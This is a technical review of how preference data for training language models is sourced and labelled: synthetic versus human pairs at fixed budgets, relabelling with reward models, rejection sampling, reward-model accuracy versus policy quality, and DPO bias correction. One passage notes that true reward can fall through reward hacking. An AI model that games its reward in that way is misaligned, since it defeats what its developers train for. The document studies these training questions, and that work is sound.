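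An 8-billion-parameter language model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, wrote the synthetic data. It took on a randomly chosen persona, wrote a request or a Reddit-style post, and then wrote two responses. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared each pair of responses 32 times, with the two in random order, and the majority vote became the label. These comparisons accounted for about 99 percent of the cost.

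The human data for summarization were the TL;DR comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For helpfulness, the main human source was HelpSteer3, in which annotators followed written guidelines. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each source, first by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the winning responses, and then by DPO on the same pairs. For 2,048 test prompts, another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answer with the preferred response in the test data.

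The unit costs imply very different dataset sizes:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarization pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| \$1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| \$13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the researchers tried both. Models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off or got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent at the \$1,000 budget, while the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that more examples from the same generator and judge add little new information.

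Models trained on up to \$1,000 of HelpSteer3 data stayed close to the untrained baseline. At \$13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization, no model trained on human data matched its best synthetic result. Llama's win rate was 59 percent with 10,000 human pairs and 72 percent with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarize before training, and small amounts of human data made it worse. Its win rate fell from 41 percent to 20 percent with 230 pairs, recovered to 42 percent with 6,000, and reached 53 percent with 12,000.

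A low budget buys thousands of synthetic pairs but only a few dozen human ones. For helpfulness, \$100 buys almost as many synthetic pairs as \$13,000 buys human pairs. When the two sets are closer in size, which one gives better results depends on the task. For Llama and Qwen, 10,000 human pairs gave better results on helpfulness than any synthetic set, including one nearly ten times as large.

The price of human labels also varies widely. The \$1.30 estimate comes from an earlier project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a language model. Banerjee and colleagues found that any price from \$1.00 to \$1.60 led to the same conclusions. But image labels can cost far less. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of nearly \$50,000 for a dataset with about 850,000 human-labelled pairs,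 or 6 cents a pair. At that price, \$1,000 would buy about 17,000 pairs, more than the largest human set in the fixed-budget trial. Comparing two images is usually quicker than comparing two long answers, so text labels may never be that cheap.

### Mixing the two sources

Banerjee and colleagues also split a \$13,000 budget between human and synthetic data, with 95 to 99 percent going to human data. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's win rate on summarization was 52 to 56 percent with the mixture, compared with 59 percent for human data alone and 72 percent for synthetic data alone.

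A shortage of human data can't explain this. With 95 percent of the budget spent on human labels, the mixed set still had 9,500 human pairs, only 500 fewer than the human-only set, along with about 33,500 synthetic pairs. The synthetic pairs seem to have interfered with what the model learned from the human pairs. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing diluted the better source. Lee and colleagues also found that combining human and AI feedback did no better than human feedback alone. Both trials pooled the data without correcting the model labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports better results from a bias correction than from simple pooling.

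### Checks on the judges

To check gpt-oss-20b, the model that scored the results, two of the paper's authors compared the same 50 pairs of responses for each task. The table shows how often they agreed with each other and with the model.

| Comparison | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator and second annotator | 80% | 60% |
| First annotator and gpt-oss-20b | 72% | 78% |
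| Second annotator and gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 66% |

With 50 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 6 or 7 points, so the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a weak standard for summaries, where the annotators' agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.21. Summarization is also the task on which human data never caught up. The annotators knew the purpose of the study, and two people can't represent the range of users' preferences.

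These checks don't cover Qwen-3-32B, which labelled the training data. Its individual votes matched its majority vote 92 percent of the time for helpfulness and 88 percent for summaries, but this consistency doesn't measure the noise rate of the labels. Any preference Qwen shares with gpt-oss-20b but not with people would also raise the measured win rate.

### Labels, prompts and responses

The trial cannot show how much of the difference comes from the labels, because the synthetic data also have different prompts and responses. The responses matter especially because supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate the winning ones before DPO begins. The synthetic winners came from a fairly recent model that could already follow instructions, while the TL;DR comparisons date from 2020. A policy could improve by imitating the newer text even if the labels were no better than chance.

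The evaluation may also favour particular formats. The researchers instructed the summarization judge to prefer a shorter, well-formatted summary over one that repeats itself or is longer than the post. Llama and Olmo began with win rates near zero on this test, so part of their gain may come from learning to write one short summary and stop. For helpfulness, the researchers modelled the synthetic conversations on Anthropic HH, the dataset that also supplied the test prompts. According to the main text, training on Anthropic HH itself worked less well than training on HelpSteer3, despite the closer match to the test data. However, according to the appendix, the researchers did not train on Anthropic HH.

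A control with random labels would show how much the policy gains without any information about preferences. Karthik and colleagues ran one for images. They generated new images for the prompts in an existing human dataset, Pick-a-Pic v2, and labelled them in several ways. They then trained the image generator SDXL with DPO and measured how well its images followed prompts:

| Images and labels | Prompt-following score |
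|---|---|
| No preference training | 74.65 |
| Original images, human labels | 76.74 |
| New images, random labels | 75.66 |
| New images, labels from one reward model | 78.04 |
| New images, labels from five reward models | 78.84 |

On the new images, random labels raised the score by 1.0 point and labels from five reward models raised it by 4.2, so about three quarters of that gain depended on the labels. The advantage over human labels is harder to interpret because the human-labelled images came from older generators, and nobody collected human labels for the new ones. Imitating only the winning new images, without DPO, scored 76.56, almost as high as DPO on the old images with human labels.

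Poor results with human data may be due to the text being compared rather than the labels. In the fixed-budget trial, models trained on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit votes, performed worse than the untrained baseline in all three model families. Banerjee and colleagues mainly blame the votes, which can reflect humour or visibility as well as helpfulness. But Lee and colleagues had tried SHP with both human and AI feedback, and found no meaningful improvement from either after correcting for length. Relabelling did not make the dataset useful there, which suggests a problem with the forum comments themselves.

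### Relabelling pairs with a reward model

In a narrower kind of trial, a reward model learns from human labels and then supplies labels for training the policy. This extra step can help, even though it can also add errors and the reward model's only information about people's preferences in that dataset comes from the same human choices. One reason is that a single human choice is a noisy record of what people prefer.

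Suppose a dataset contains many similar pairs of answers, each labelled once, and people choose the more concise answer 70 percent of the time. A large policy can memorise every label, including the 30 percent that favour the longer answer. A reward model that learns the general pattern instead scores each concise answer about 0.85 higher than the longer one, which corresponds to a 70 percent preference. Its labels disagree with 30 percent of the recorded choices but reflect people's overall preferences more closely than the individual choices do.

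Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the policy to reproduce these score differences. With $\rho(y)$ again standing for the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \beta \log \frac{\rho(y_1)}{\rho(y_2)}\right)^2\right]$$

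The first two terms give the difference in reward, and the last gives the difference implied by the policy. For a lead of 0.85 and $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is smallest when the odds of the concise answer are about 5.4 times what they were under the reference model. Raising the odds further increases this loss, whereas the DPO loss on a single label keeps falling as the odds rise.

DPO can even make the winner less likely. If the winner and loser both start with a probability of 0.3, and training lowers these probabilities to 0.03 and 0.0003, the winner becomes 100 times as likely as the loser. The loss falls, even though 97 percent of the probability now goes to other responses. Distillation limits this ratio but does not determine the winner's own probability. Fisch and colleagues therefore also tested versions with a penalty for making the reference model's usual responses unlikely.

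Their main experiment used the same pairs for every method. They labelled summaries with a reward model as the preference oracle, then chose 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20 to 80 percent. Every label was correct according to the oracle, but the choice of pairs misrepresented how length relates to quality. When the longer summary won in half of the pairs or fewer, policies trained by distillation earned significantly more reward from the oracle than those trained by DPO. The policies and the reward models used for distillation started from the same small language model, so this advantage did not depend on a larger reward model.

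Without the deliberate skew, relabelling made little difference. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, an LLM judge preferred the distilled policy to the initial policy 65.6 percent of the time, and preferred the DPO policy to the initial policy 64.2 percent of the time. When the judge compared the distilled and DPO policies directly, each won 48.2 percent of the time.

Distillation also handles ties more naturally than winner-and-loser labels. If the reward model gives two responses equal scores, distillation trains the policy to keep their relative odds unchanged, whereas a binary label trains it to favour one of them. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, found that about 17 percent of pairs in UltraFeedback had equal scores. They train on both the reward differences and the recorded winners, and report better results than with DPO.

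Developers can also use new scores to decide which existing pairs to keep. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) rescored several public DPO datasets and used them to build a smaller mixture that outperformed larger individual datasets. The selection also changed the prompts and responses, so the gain was not due to better labels alone.

### Labelling new pairs

A reward model can also label new responses that are closer to those the policy will eventually produce, which improves coverage without new human labels.

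Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons. It predicted 73 percent of held-out human choices between summaries and 70 percent of those between chat responses. For each prompt, the initial policy wrote 64 responses, and a procedure called rejection sampling selected eight. The procedure accepts a response $y$ with probability

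$$\exp\left(\frac{r(y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the responses still available. At $\beta = 0.5$, a response half a point below the best has a 37 percent chance of acceptance, and one that is two points below has a 2 percent chance. With enough candidates, the accepted responses follow the distribution of the optimal policy for that reward model. The reward model then labels pairs of accepted responses, and DPO trains the policy on them.

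The next table compares this procedure with DPO on the human pairs and with relabelling ordinary samples from the initial policy. The LLM judge compared each policy's response with a reference text, while human raters saw responses from all three policies and picked the best.

| Training pairs | Summaries: LLM judge | Summaries: people | Chat: LLM judge | Chat: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
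| Ordinary samples, model labels | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Rejection-sampled responses, model labels | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

Rejection sampling gave the best results on every measure. For ordinary samples of summaries, the automatic judge scored relabelling slightly above training on human labels, but people chose the relabelled policy only half as often. Part of this gap could arise because people picked one winner among three, and two similar policies can split the votes. But people also rated the relabelled policy's summaries lower on a five-point scale (3.74 against 3.84), and the order was the same with a second loss function.

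Rejection sampling's advantage on summaries almost disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter policy, the same size as the reward model. The policy's win rate, as scored by the judge, was 85.0 percent with human labels and 86.0 percent with rejection sampling. On chat, rejection sampling still led by 70.3 to 52.8 percent. On some tasks but not others, a larger policy may therefore learn from human labels much of what the reward model learns.

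Xiong and colleagues suspect that the gains arise because a reward function is simpler to learn than a policy, so a reward model may generalise better from the same number of comparisons. Their experiment used a larger reward model as the preference oracle. A policy trained with DPO on 77,000 of the oracle's labels scored 2.15 on that oracle, compared with 2.25 for rejection sampling.

### Conditions for failure

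Rejection sampling can fail if good responses are rare. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a typical response scores one point below the best possible response and $\beta$ is 0.1. The acceptance rate is then about 1 in 22,000, so 64 candidates are far too few. The software still returns eight responses because it measures candidates against the best of the 64, but those eight don't represent the intended policy. Xiong and colleagues warn that training on them can give worse results than ordinary DPO.

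The solution is a multi-step method that approaches the target gradually, lowering $\beta$ a little at a time so that each set of responses is only slightly better than the last. In the example, using 11 steps raises the acceptance rate to about 40 percent at each step. In the experiment, the multi-step method scored 2.59, compared with 2.67 for a policy that used the same total number of oracle labels but collected two thirds of them during training. Relabelling thus achieved most of the gain from getting oracle labels for new responses.

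Model labels work only while the reward model remains accurate on the new responses, which differ more from the ones humans compared as the policy improves. Xiong and colleagues consider new human feedback better for that reason. A reward model can also have too little data to begin with, as SURF's did in the hopper tasks, where it had only ten labelled pairs.

Relabelling also does not remove a bias that the reward model learned from its training data. In Fisch and colleagues' skewed datasets, five reward models generally worked better than one when shorter summaries won more often. The researchers had trained each of the five on a subset with a different relationship between length and preference, which worked because they already knew that length was the problem. Combining versions of a single reward model from different stages of its training brought no improvement.

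## Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

A more accurate reward model usually picks better responses from a fixed set, but reinforcement learning on its scores does not reliably give a better policy. Most of the evidence comes from online training, so only part of it applies to a fixed dataset.

### Choosing responses and training on them

Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on *RewardBench 2* predict a reward model's usefulness. They began with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models selected one. The prompts covered mathematics, coding, factual questions and following instructions. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the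 responses they selected.

The link between reward model accuracy and policy quality was much weaker when 17 reward models trained the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for online reinforcement learning. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
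| Built on Tulu, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the top row differ by up to 19 points in benchmark score, but the policies trained with them using PPO differ by only about one point. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and chose the best responses, but they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 when the three that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on flipped labels are excluded.

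Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. This advice is based on one policy and three reward models from other lineages, and it is unclear why lineage matters.

Accuracy also predicts policy quality poorly when the reward models being compared are about equally accurate. *R-Align* (2026) studied LLM judges that explain their verdicts, and found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy on three benchmarks and the quality of the trained policies. On HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks, all the judges were right 73 to 76 percent of the time. A stricter score on that benchmark, which also checked the judges' reasons, had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality.

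Ma and colleagues report that a reward model's accuracy on their personalised pairs predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than its accuracy on an earlier personalised benchmark does. But they scored the policies with the same lists of users' wishes they had used to build the pairs, which makes a high correlation more likely.

### The spread of the scores

Accuracy is weakly linked to policy quality partly because it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for policy-gradient methods such as PPO. These methods sample responses from the policy and make those with above-average scores more likely.

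Suppose a policy writes responses A and B about half the time each and almost never writes C. A is truly the best and C the worst. Two reward models both order all three correctly and use the same range of scores:

| Reward model | A | B | C | Policy's average score | Push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Narrow | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.95 | 0.025 |

In a simple policy with one adjustable number per response, the push is the response's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. This is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for the wide model and $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$ for the narrow one. The policy therefore takes ten times as long to move from B to A under the narrow model, even though both models are perfectly accurate.

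Razin and colleagues measure the spread by reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses that the policy itself writes. It is 0.25 for the wide model and 0.0025 for the narrow one. They prove that the time $t$ needed to raise the true reward by a given amount satisfies

$$t \ \ge\ \frac{c}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]\big)^{1/3}}$$

where $\pi$ is the initial policy and $c$ depends on the size of the increase and on the network. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold. The best reward model also depends on the policy. For a policy that mostly writes B and C, the narrow model would be the faster teacher, because it puts those two responses 1.9 apart instead of 1.

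In an experiment, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the preference oracle. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training prompts whose response pairs came from the policy, Pythia-2.8B. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by other models. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the oracle's scores without changing their order.

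| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed oracle | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlations are largely due to the squeezed oracle, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. The sample is also small, with only six reward models. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94.

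Accuracy matters more as training continues. In the first couple of passes, a learned reward model could improve the policy faster than the oracle's scores did. Its gains levelled off sooner, however, and the true reward could then fall through reward hacking. High variance did not make up for poor accuracy. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the true reward.

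### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Some mistakes by a reward model do no damage in policy-gradient training, and a few speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort them by their effect on the true reward:

- An error is harmful if a bad response gets a high score. A middling score can also do harm if the policy writes the bad response more often than the best one.
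- An error is usually harmless if the policy hardly ever writes the response, or if the wrong score is still below the policy's average.
- An error can be helpful if a mediocre response gets a low score and the policy writes it more often than the best one.

One of their simulations shows how an error can help. The policy writes the best response 5 percent of the time, a mediocre one 50 percent of the time and bad ones otherwise. The true rewards of these responses are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is 0. The push towards the best response is $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, compared with $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ for the mediocre one, so the policy first settles on the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time.

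If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward drops to −0.9. The push towards the best response becomes $0.05 \times 1.9 = 0.095$, and the push on the mediocre one becomes $0.5 \times (-0.1) = -0.05$. The policy reaches the best response sooner, even though this reward model does not distinguish mediocre responses from bad ones.

Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the oracle. Their results for each reward model give the following rank correlations between accuracy and the gain in true reward:

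| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.18 |

For every policy, accuracy on the benchmark prompts was a worse guide than accuracy on the training prompts. Accuracy on the training prompts was also a poor guide, partly because all 13 reward models scored between 78 and 86 percent on those prompts. With so few reward models, only the correlation of −0.89 clearly differs from zero.

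The same reward model can also have opposite effects on different policies. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ordered 83 percent of the training pairs correctly and gave OLMo its largest gain. When the same model was used to train the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the true reward collapsed, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the initial policy's less than 1 percent of the time.

Shang and colleagues also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ordering as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain was never higher than about 0.4.

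### What carries over to offline DPO

In offline DPO with ordinary labels, the loss depends only on which response won, so the size of the score difference has no effect. The wide and narrow models above would both label A the winner over B, and the two policies would train identically. The squeezed oracle would label every pair correctly for DPO, even though a policy trained on its scores with policy gradient would learn slowly.

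The spread of the scores matters again if training uses their values directly. In the distillation method of Fisch and colleagues, with $\beta = 0.5$, the wide model would raise the odds of A over B 7.4-fold and the narrow one only 1.2-fold. In control tasks, an offline algorithm such as IQL trains on the rewards themselves, so dividing them all by ten keeps the policy closer to copying the recordings. Ties can also spoil ordinary labels, and Malik and colleagues found that LLM judges often gave several responses the same rating when asked to rate them one at a time.

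The advice to measure a reward model's accuracy on the kind of responses it will label applies fully to offline DPO. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reward model that had seen no pairs from the policy would mislabel about 24 percent of UltraFeedback pairs but 41 percent of pairs of the policy's own responses. The one trained only on the policy's pairs would mislabel 37 percent of the UltraFeedback pairs and 34 percent of the policy's. So which model labels more accurately depends on where the developer gets the responses.

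Most reward errors that are harmless or helpful under policy gradient are not so under DPO, because DPO counts every pair in the dataset, while policy gradient gives little weight to responses that the policy rarely writes. In the simple policy with one number per response, a DPO label raises the winner's number and lowers the loser's by the same amount, however rare either response is. A pair that compares the best response with the mediocre one therefore helps the best response directly, so there is no slow phase for an error to shorten. If a label wrongly ranks a bad response above the mediocre one, DPO learns the wrong order.

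Two equally accurate labellers can produce different policies. Suppose a pipeline keeps only the best and worst of four responses, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did. A labeller that swaps the middle two responses and one that swaps the top two each get one of the six possible pairs wrong. The first still selects the correct training pair, but the second marks the second-best response as the one the policy should prefer.

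Best-of-N selection is probably a better guide to this kind of labelling than PPO is. Best-of-N and this labelling both depend only on how the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. DPO has no such guarantee. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theorem establishes how much a lower DPO loss raises the expected reward.

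It is also unclear whether the language model a labeller was built on matters in offline learning. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, but this bias should largely cancel if the same policy generated both responses in a pair.

Few studies test these predictions by training policies offline on labels from different reward models. *WildReward* (2026) had different reward models choose the best and worst of four responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained Llama on the resulting pairs with DPO. This offline training barely improved the policy, so the results could not distinguish good reward models from poor ones. Online DPO improved it, but also used eight responses per prompt instead of four. *WildReward* recommends online DPO for comparing reward models, but that would not show whether a more accurate reward model gives a better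 policy offline.

The offline result may be specific to that policy, which had already been trained extensively. In Malik and colleagues' comparison, DPO raised the average score of the less extensively trained Tulu 3 8B SFT from 54.1 to 60.3, close to the best PPO result of 60.7.

### Learned models as the truth

The experiments of Razin and Shang and their colleagues mainly use ArmoRM to measure both the accuracy of reward models and the quality of policies. People might disagree with ArmoRM about either. If a reward model shares ArmoRM's mistakes, it will look more accurate than it is, and the policy trained with it will look better than it is.

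The conclusion can depend on the choice of oracle. Shang and colleagues repeated the test on the 1-billion-parameter Llama with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the oracle. The rank correlation between accuracy on the training prompts and the gain in true reward rose from −0.11 to 0.76. Five of the 13 reward models in this test belong to the same Skywork series as the new oracle, and they produced the five largest gains. With ArmoRM as the oracle, the same five had ranked between fifth and ninth. They may train better policies, or their gains may look larger because they score responses much as the new oracle does. The results also varied by about 0.1 between runs, so the exact order is uncertain.

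*Random Is Hard to Beat* likewise uses the same list of reward models and LLM judges to label training pairs and to judge the trained policies. Using a different judge helps only if it makes different errors. When a GPT-4 judge scored the 3-billion-parameter Llama policies of Shang and colleagues, the policy from the reward model that agreed least with ArmoRM had the highest win rate, 77 percent, and the policy from the one that agreed most had the lowest, 65 percent. Either accuracy measured against ArmoRM is a poor guide to quality, or the GPT-4 judge rewards something that ArmoRM does not.

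Human evaluation could help decide between these explanations. Frick and colleagues put nine DPO-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes in six days. Each model was in about 2,000 comparisons, which gave its overall win rate a standard error of about one percentage point. Each pair of models received only about 190 votes, so the standard error for a pair was nearly four points. All 12,190 votes would cost about \$16,000 at the \$1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues assumed.

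## Correcting model labels with a small human sample

A thousand human labels may be too few to train a good policy, but they can be enough to measure how a preference model errs. Some methods therefore train on model labels for every pair, estimate the error from the pairs that people also labelled, and subtract it. In the fixed-budget trial, combining human and model labels without this correction usually did worse than using the better source alone.

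Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. An LLM judge picks the longer answer in 71 percent of 3,000 pairs. In another 1,000 pairs from the same source, the judge picks it 70 percent of the time and people pick it 55 percent of the time. The judge overstates the preference by 15 points in this second set, so the developer subtracts 15 from 71 to get a corrected estimate of 56 percent. Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference.

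A developer can correct a judge's labels with a small human sample without knowing why the judge errs. This helps because correcting for a guessed cause can make the judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a method that removes a judge's preference for length. On a set of summaries where humans scored longer ones higher, the method reduced the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 52 to 43 percent.

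### The corrected DPO loss

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* builds this correction into DPO for image generators and calls the result DeDPO. Let $q$ be the policy's implied probability that A beats B, and let the label $t$ be 1 if A won and 0 if B won, or something in between if the labeller is unsure. The DPO loss on the pair is

$$\ell(q,t) = -t\log q - (1-t)\log(1-q)$$

People label $n$ pairs chosen at random, and a model labels those pairs and $N$ others. With $z$ for a human label and $\hat z$ for a model label, the corrected loss is

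$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeDPO}} = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(q,\hat z) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} \big[\ell(q,z) - \ell(q,\hat z)\big]$$

For a given policy, let $H$ be the expected loss on a random pair with a human label, and $M$ the expected loss with a model label. The first sum has expectation $M$. The second has expectation $H - M$, because the human pairs are a random sample of the same population. Their total therefore has expectation $H$, the expected loss if people had labelled every pair, however bad the model labels are. The rDPO correction for random flips also recovers the clean loss on average, but it needs a known flip rate, whereas DeDPO uses the human sample to measure the model's labelling errors.

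The effect on a single pair is easier to see after some rearranging. The loss is linear in $t$, so the terms for a human-labelled pair combine into one ordinary loss with the target

$$\hat z + \frac{n+N}{n}\,(z - \hat z)$$

With 1,000 human-labelled pairs and 3,000 labelled only by the model, the multiplier is 4. If the model label is 0.8 and the person chooses B, the target is $0.8 + 4(0 - 0.8) = -2.4$. If the person chooses A, it is 1.6. Both targets fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability because each human label also represents three pairs that nobody checked.

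Suppose people are evenly split on pairs that the model labels 0.8. The targets on the human-labelled quarter average $-0.4$, while the other three quarters keep their target of 0.8. The overall average is 0.5, which is correct.

The correction increases variance. When the policy's implied preference probability for a pair is 0.5, a target of $-2.4$ produces a gradient almost six times as large as an ordinary label of 0 would. As with rDPO, the loss on a pair with a negative target has no lower limit, so a large network could memorise one person's unusual choice.

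### How much the model labels add

Suppose a dataset has 40 similar pairs, all with a model label of 0.8, and people have labelled ten of them. The average of the 40 targets is exactly the share of those ten pairs on which people chose A. The model labels cancel out, so the estimate is as uncertain as one from the ten human labels alone. Model labels reduce the uncertainty only if they distinguish pairs on which people choose A from pairs on which people choose B.

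Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out the limit for estimating an average score, such as a language model's win rate. If $\rho$ is the correlation between human and model labels, the best possible correction makes $n$ human labels worth

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}}$$

When wins are evenly split and the judge errs equally often in both directions, $\rho$ is twice the judge's accuracy, minus one. With a judge that is 83 percent accurate, 1,000 human labels would be worth about 1,490 if the judge labelled 3,000 more pairs, and at most about 1,770 however many it labelled.

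A judge can agree with people often and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If people prefer a new model's answers 94.7 percent of the time, a judge that picks the new model at random 94.7 percent of the time agrees with them on about 90 percent of pairs, yet its labels are uncorrelated with theirs. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed when its agreement with the true scores is no higher than the score of the model under evaluation. In their tests on two benchmarks, yes-or-no verdicts reduced the number by more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

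These results concern evaluation, but each training step also follows an average over pairs, so a similar limit probably applies to training. A theorem in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* does not show that adding model labels helps, even though its bound on the squared error in the policy's score differences has a factor of $1/(n+N)$, as if every pair had a human label. The constant in the proof grows roughly with the square of the multiplier. With 1,000 human labels and 3,000 model labels, the bound is therefore proportional to $16/4{,}000$, compared with $1/1{,}000$ for the human labels alone.

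A developer can limit the variance by giving the model labels less weight. The DeDPO loss can also be written as

$$\hat H + \lambda\,\big(\hat M_{\text{other}} - \hat M_{\text{human}}\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N}{n+N}$$

where $\hat H$ is the average loss with human labels, and the two $\hat M$ terms are the average losses with model labels on the other pairs and on the human-labelled pairs. The bracket has expectation zero, so any fixed $\lambda$ gives an unbiased loss, and $\lambda = 0$ means training on human labels alone. The DeDPO experiments put equal numbers of human-labelled and other pairs in every training batch, which reduces $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 0.5. The target of $-2.4$ becomes $-0.8$, although the policy sees each human-labelled pair more often.

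### Results with images

The main image experiment used 5,000 filtered pairs from Pick-a-Pic. People's labels were available for 1,250 of them, and Qwen2.5-VL, which agreed with people about 83 percent of the time, labelled the other 3,750. The researchers trained two image generators, SD1.5 and the larger SDXL. Two reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, scored the images. The ImageReward columns give the share of prompts for which each policy's image was the best of five. The fifth policy, which the table omits, learned by imitation only.

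| Training labels | SD1.5, PickScore | SD1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 16.0% | 22.57 | 18.7% |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 model, uncorrected | 21.71 | 19.4% | 22.61 | 19.6% |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 model, corrected | 21.91 | 22.4% | 22.83 | 21.9% |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 26.9% | 22.84 | 22.2% |

The corrected policies matched those trained entirely on human labels on PickScore, with a quarter of the human labels. On ImageReward, SDXL came close, but SD1.5 closed only 39 percent of the gap between uncorrected mixing and full human labelling. If the limit for averages applied here, 1,250 human labels would be worth about 1,900, not 5,000. The match on PickScore may therefore mean that the last few thousand human labels add little that it can measure.

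About 20 people also judged around 800 pairs of SD1.5 or SDXL images per comparison, without knowing which policy had made each image. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected policy to the uncorrected one 54.1 percent of the time overall and 57.3 percent of the time for visual quality. They preferred the policy with full human labels to the corrected one 54.0 percent of the time overall.

The correction should matter most where the judge is most biased, and the PickScore gains followed this pattern. The correction beat uncorrected mixing by 0.20 and 0.22 points on Pick-a-Pic, but by only 0.02 and 0.03 on HPDv2, where the judge agreed with people about 93 percent of the time. The ImageReward gains were 2 to 3 percentage points on both datasets. HPDv2 is also a poor test of labels, because SD1.5 had the same PickScore with 1,250 human labels as with 5,000.

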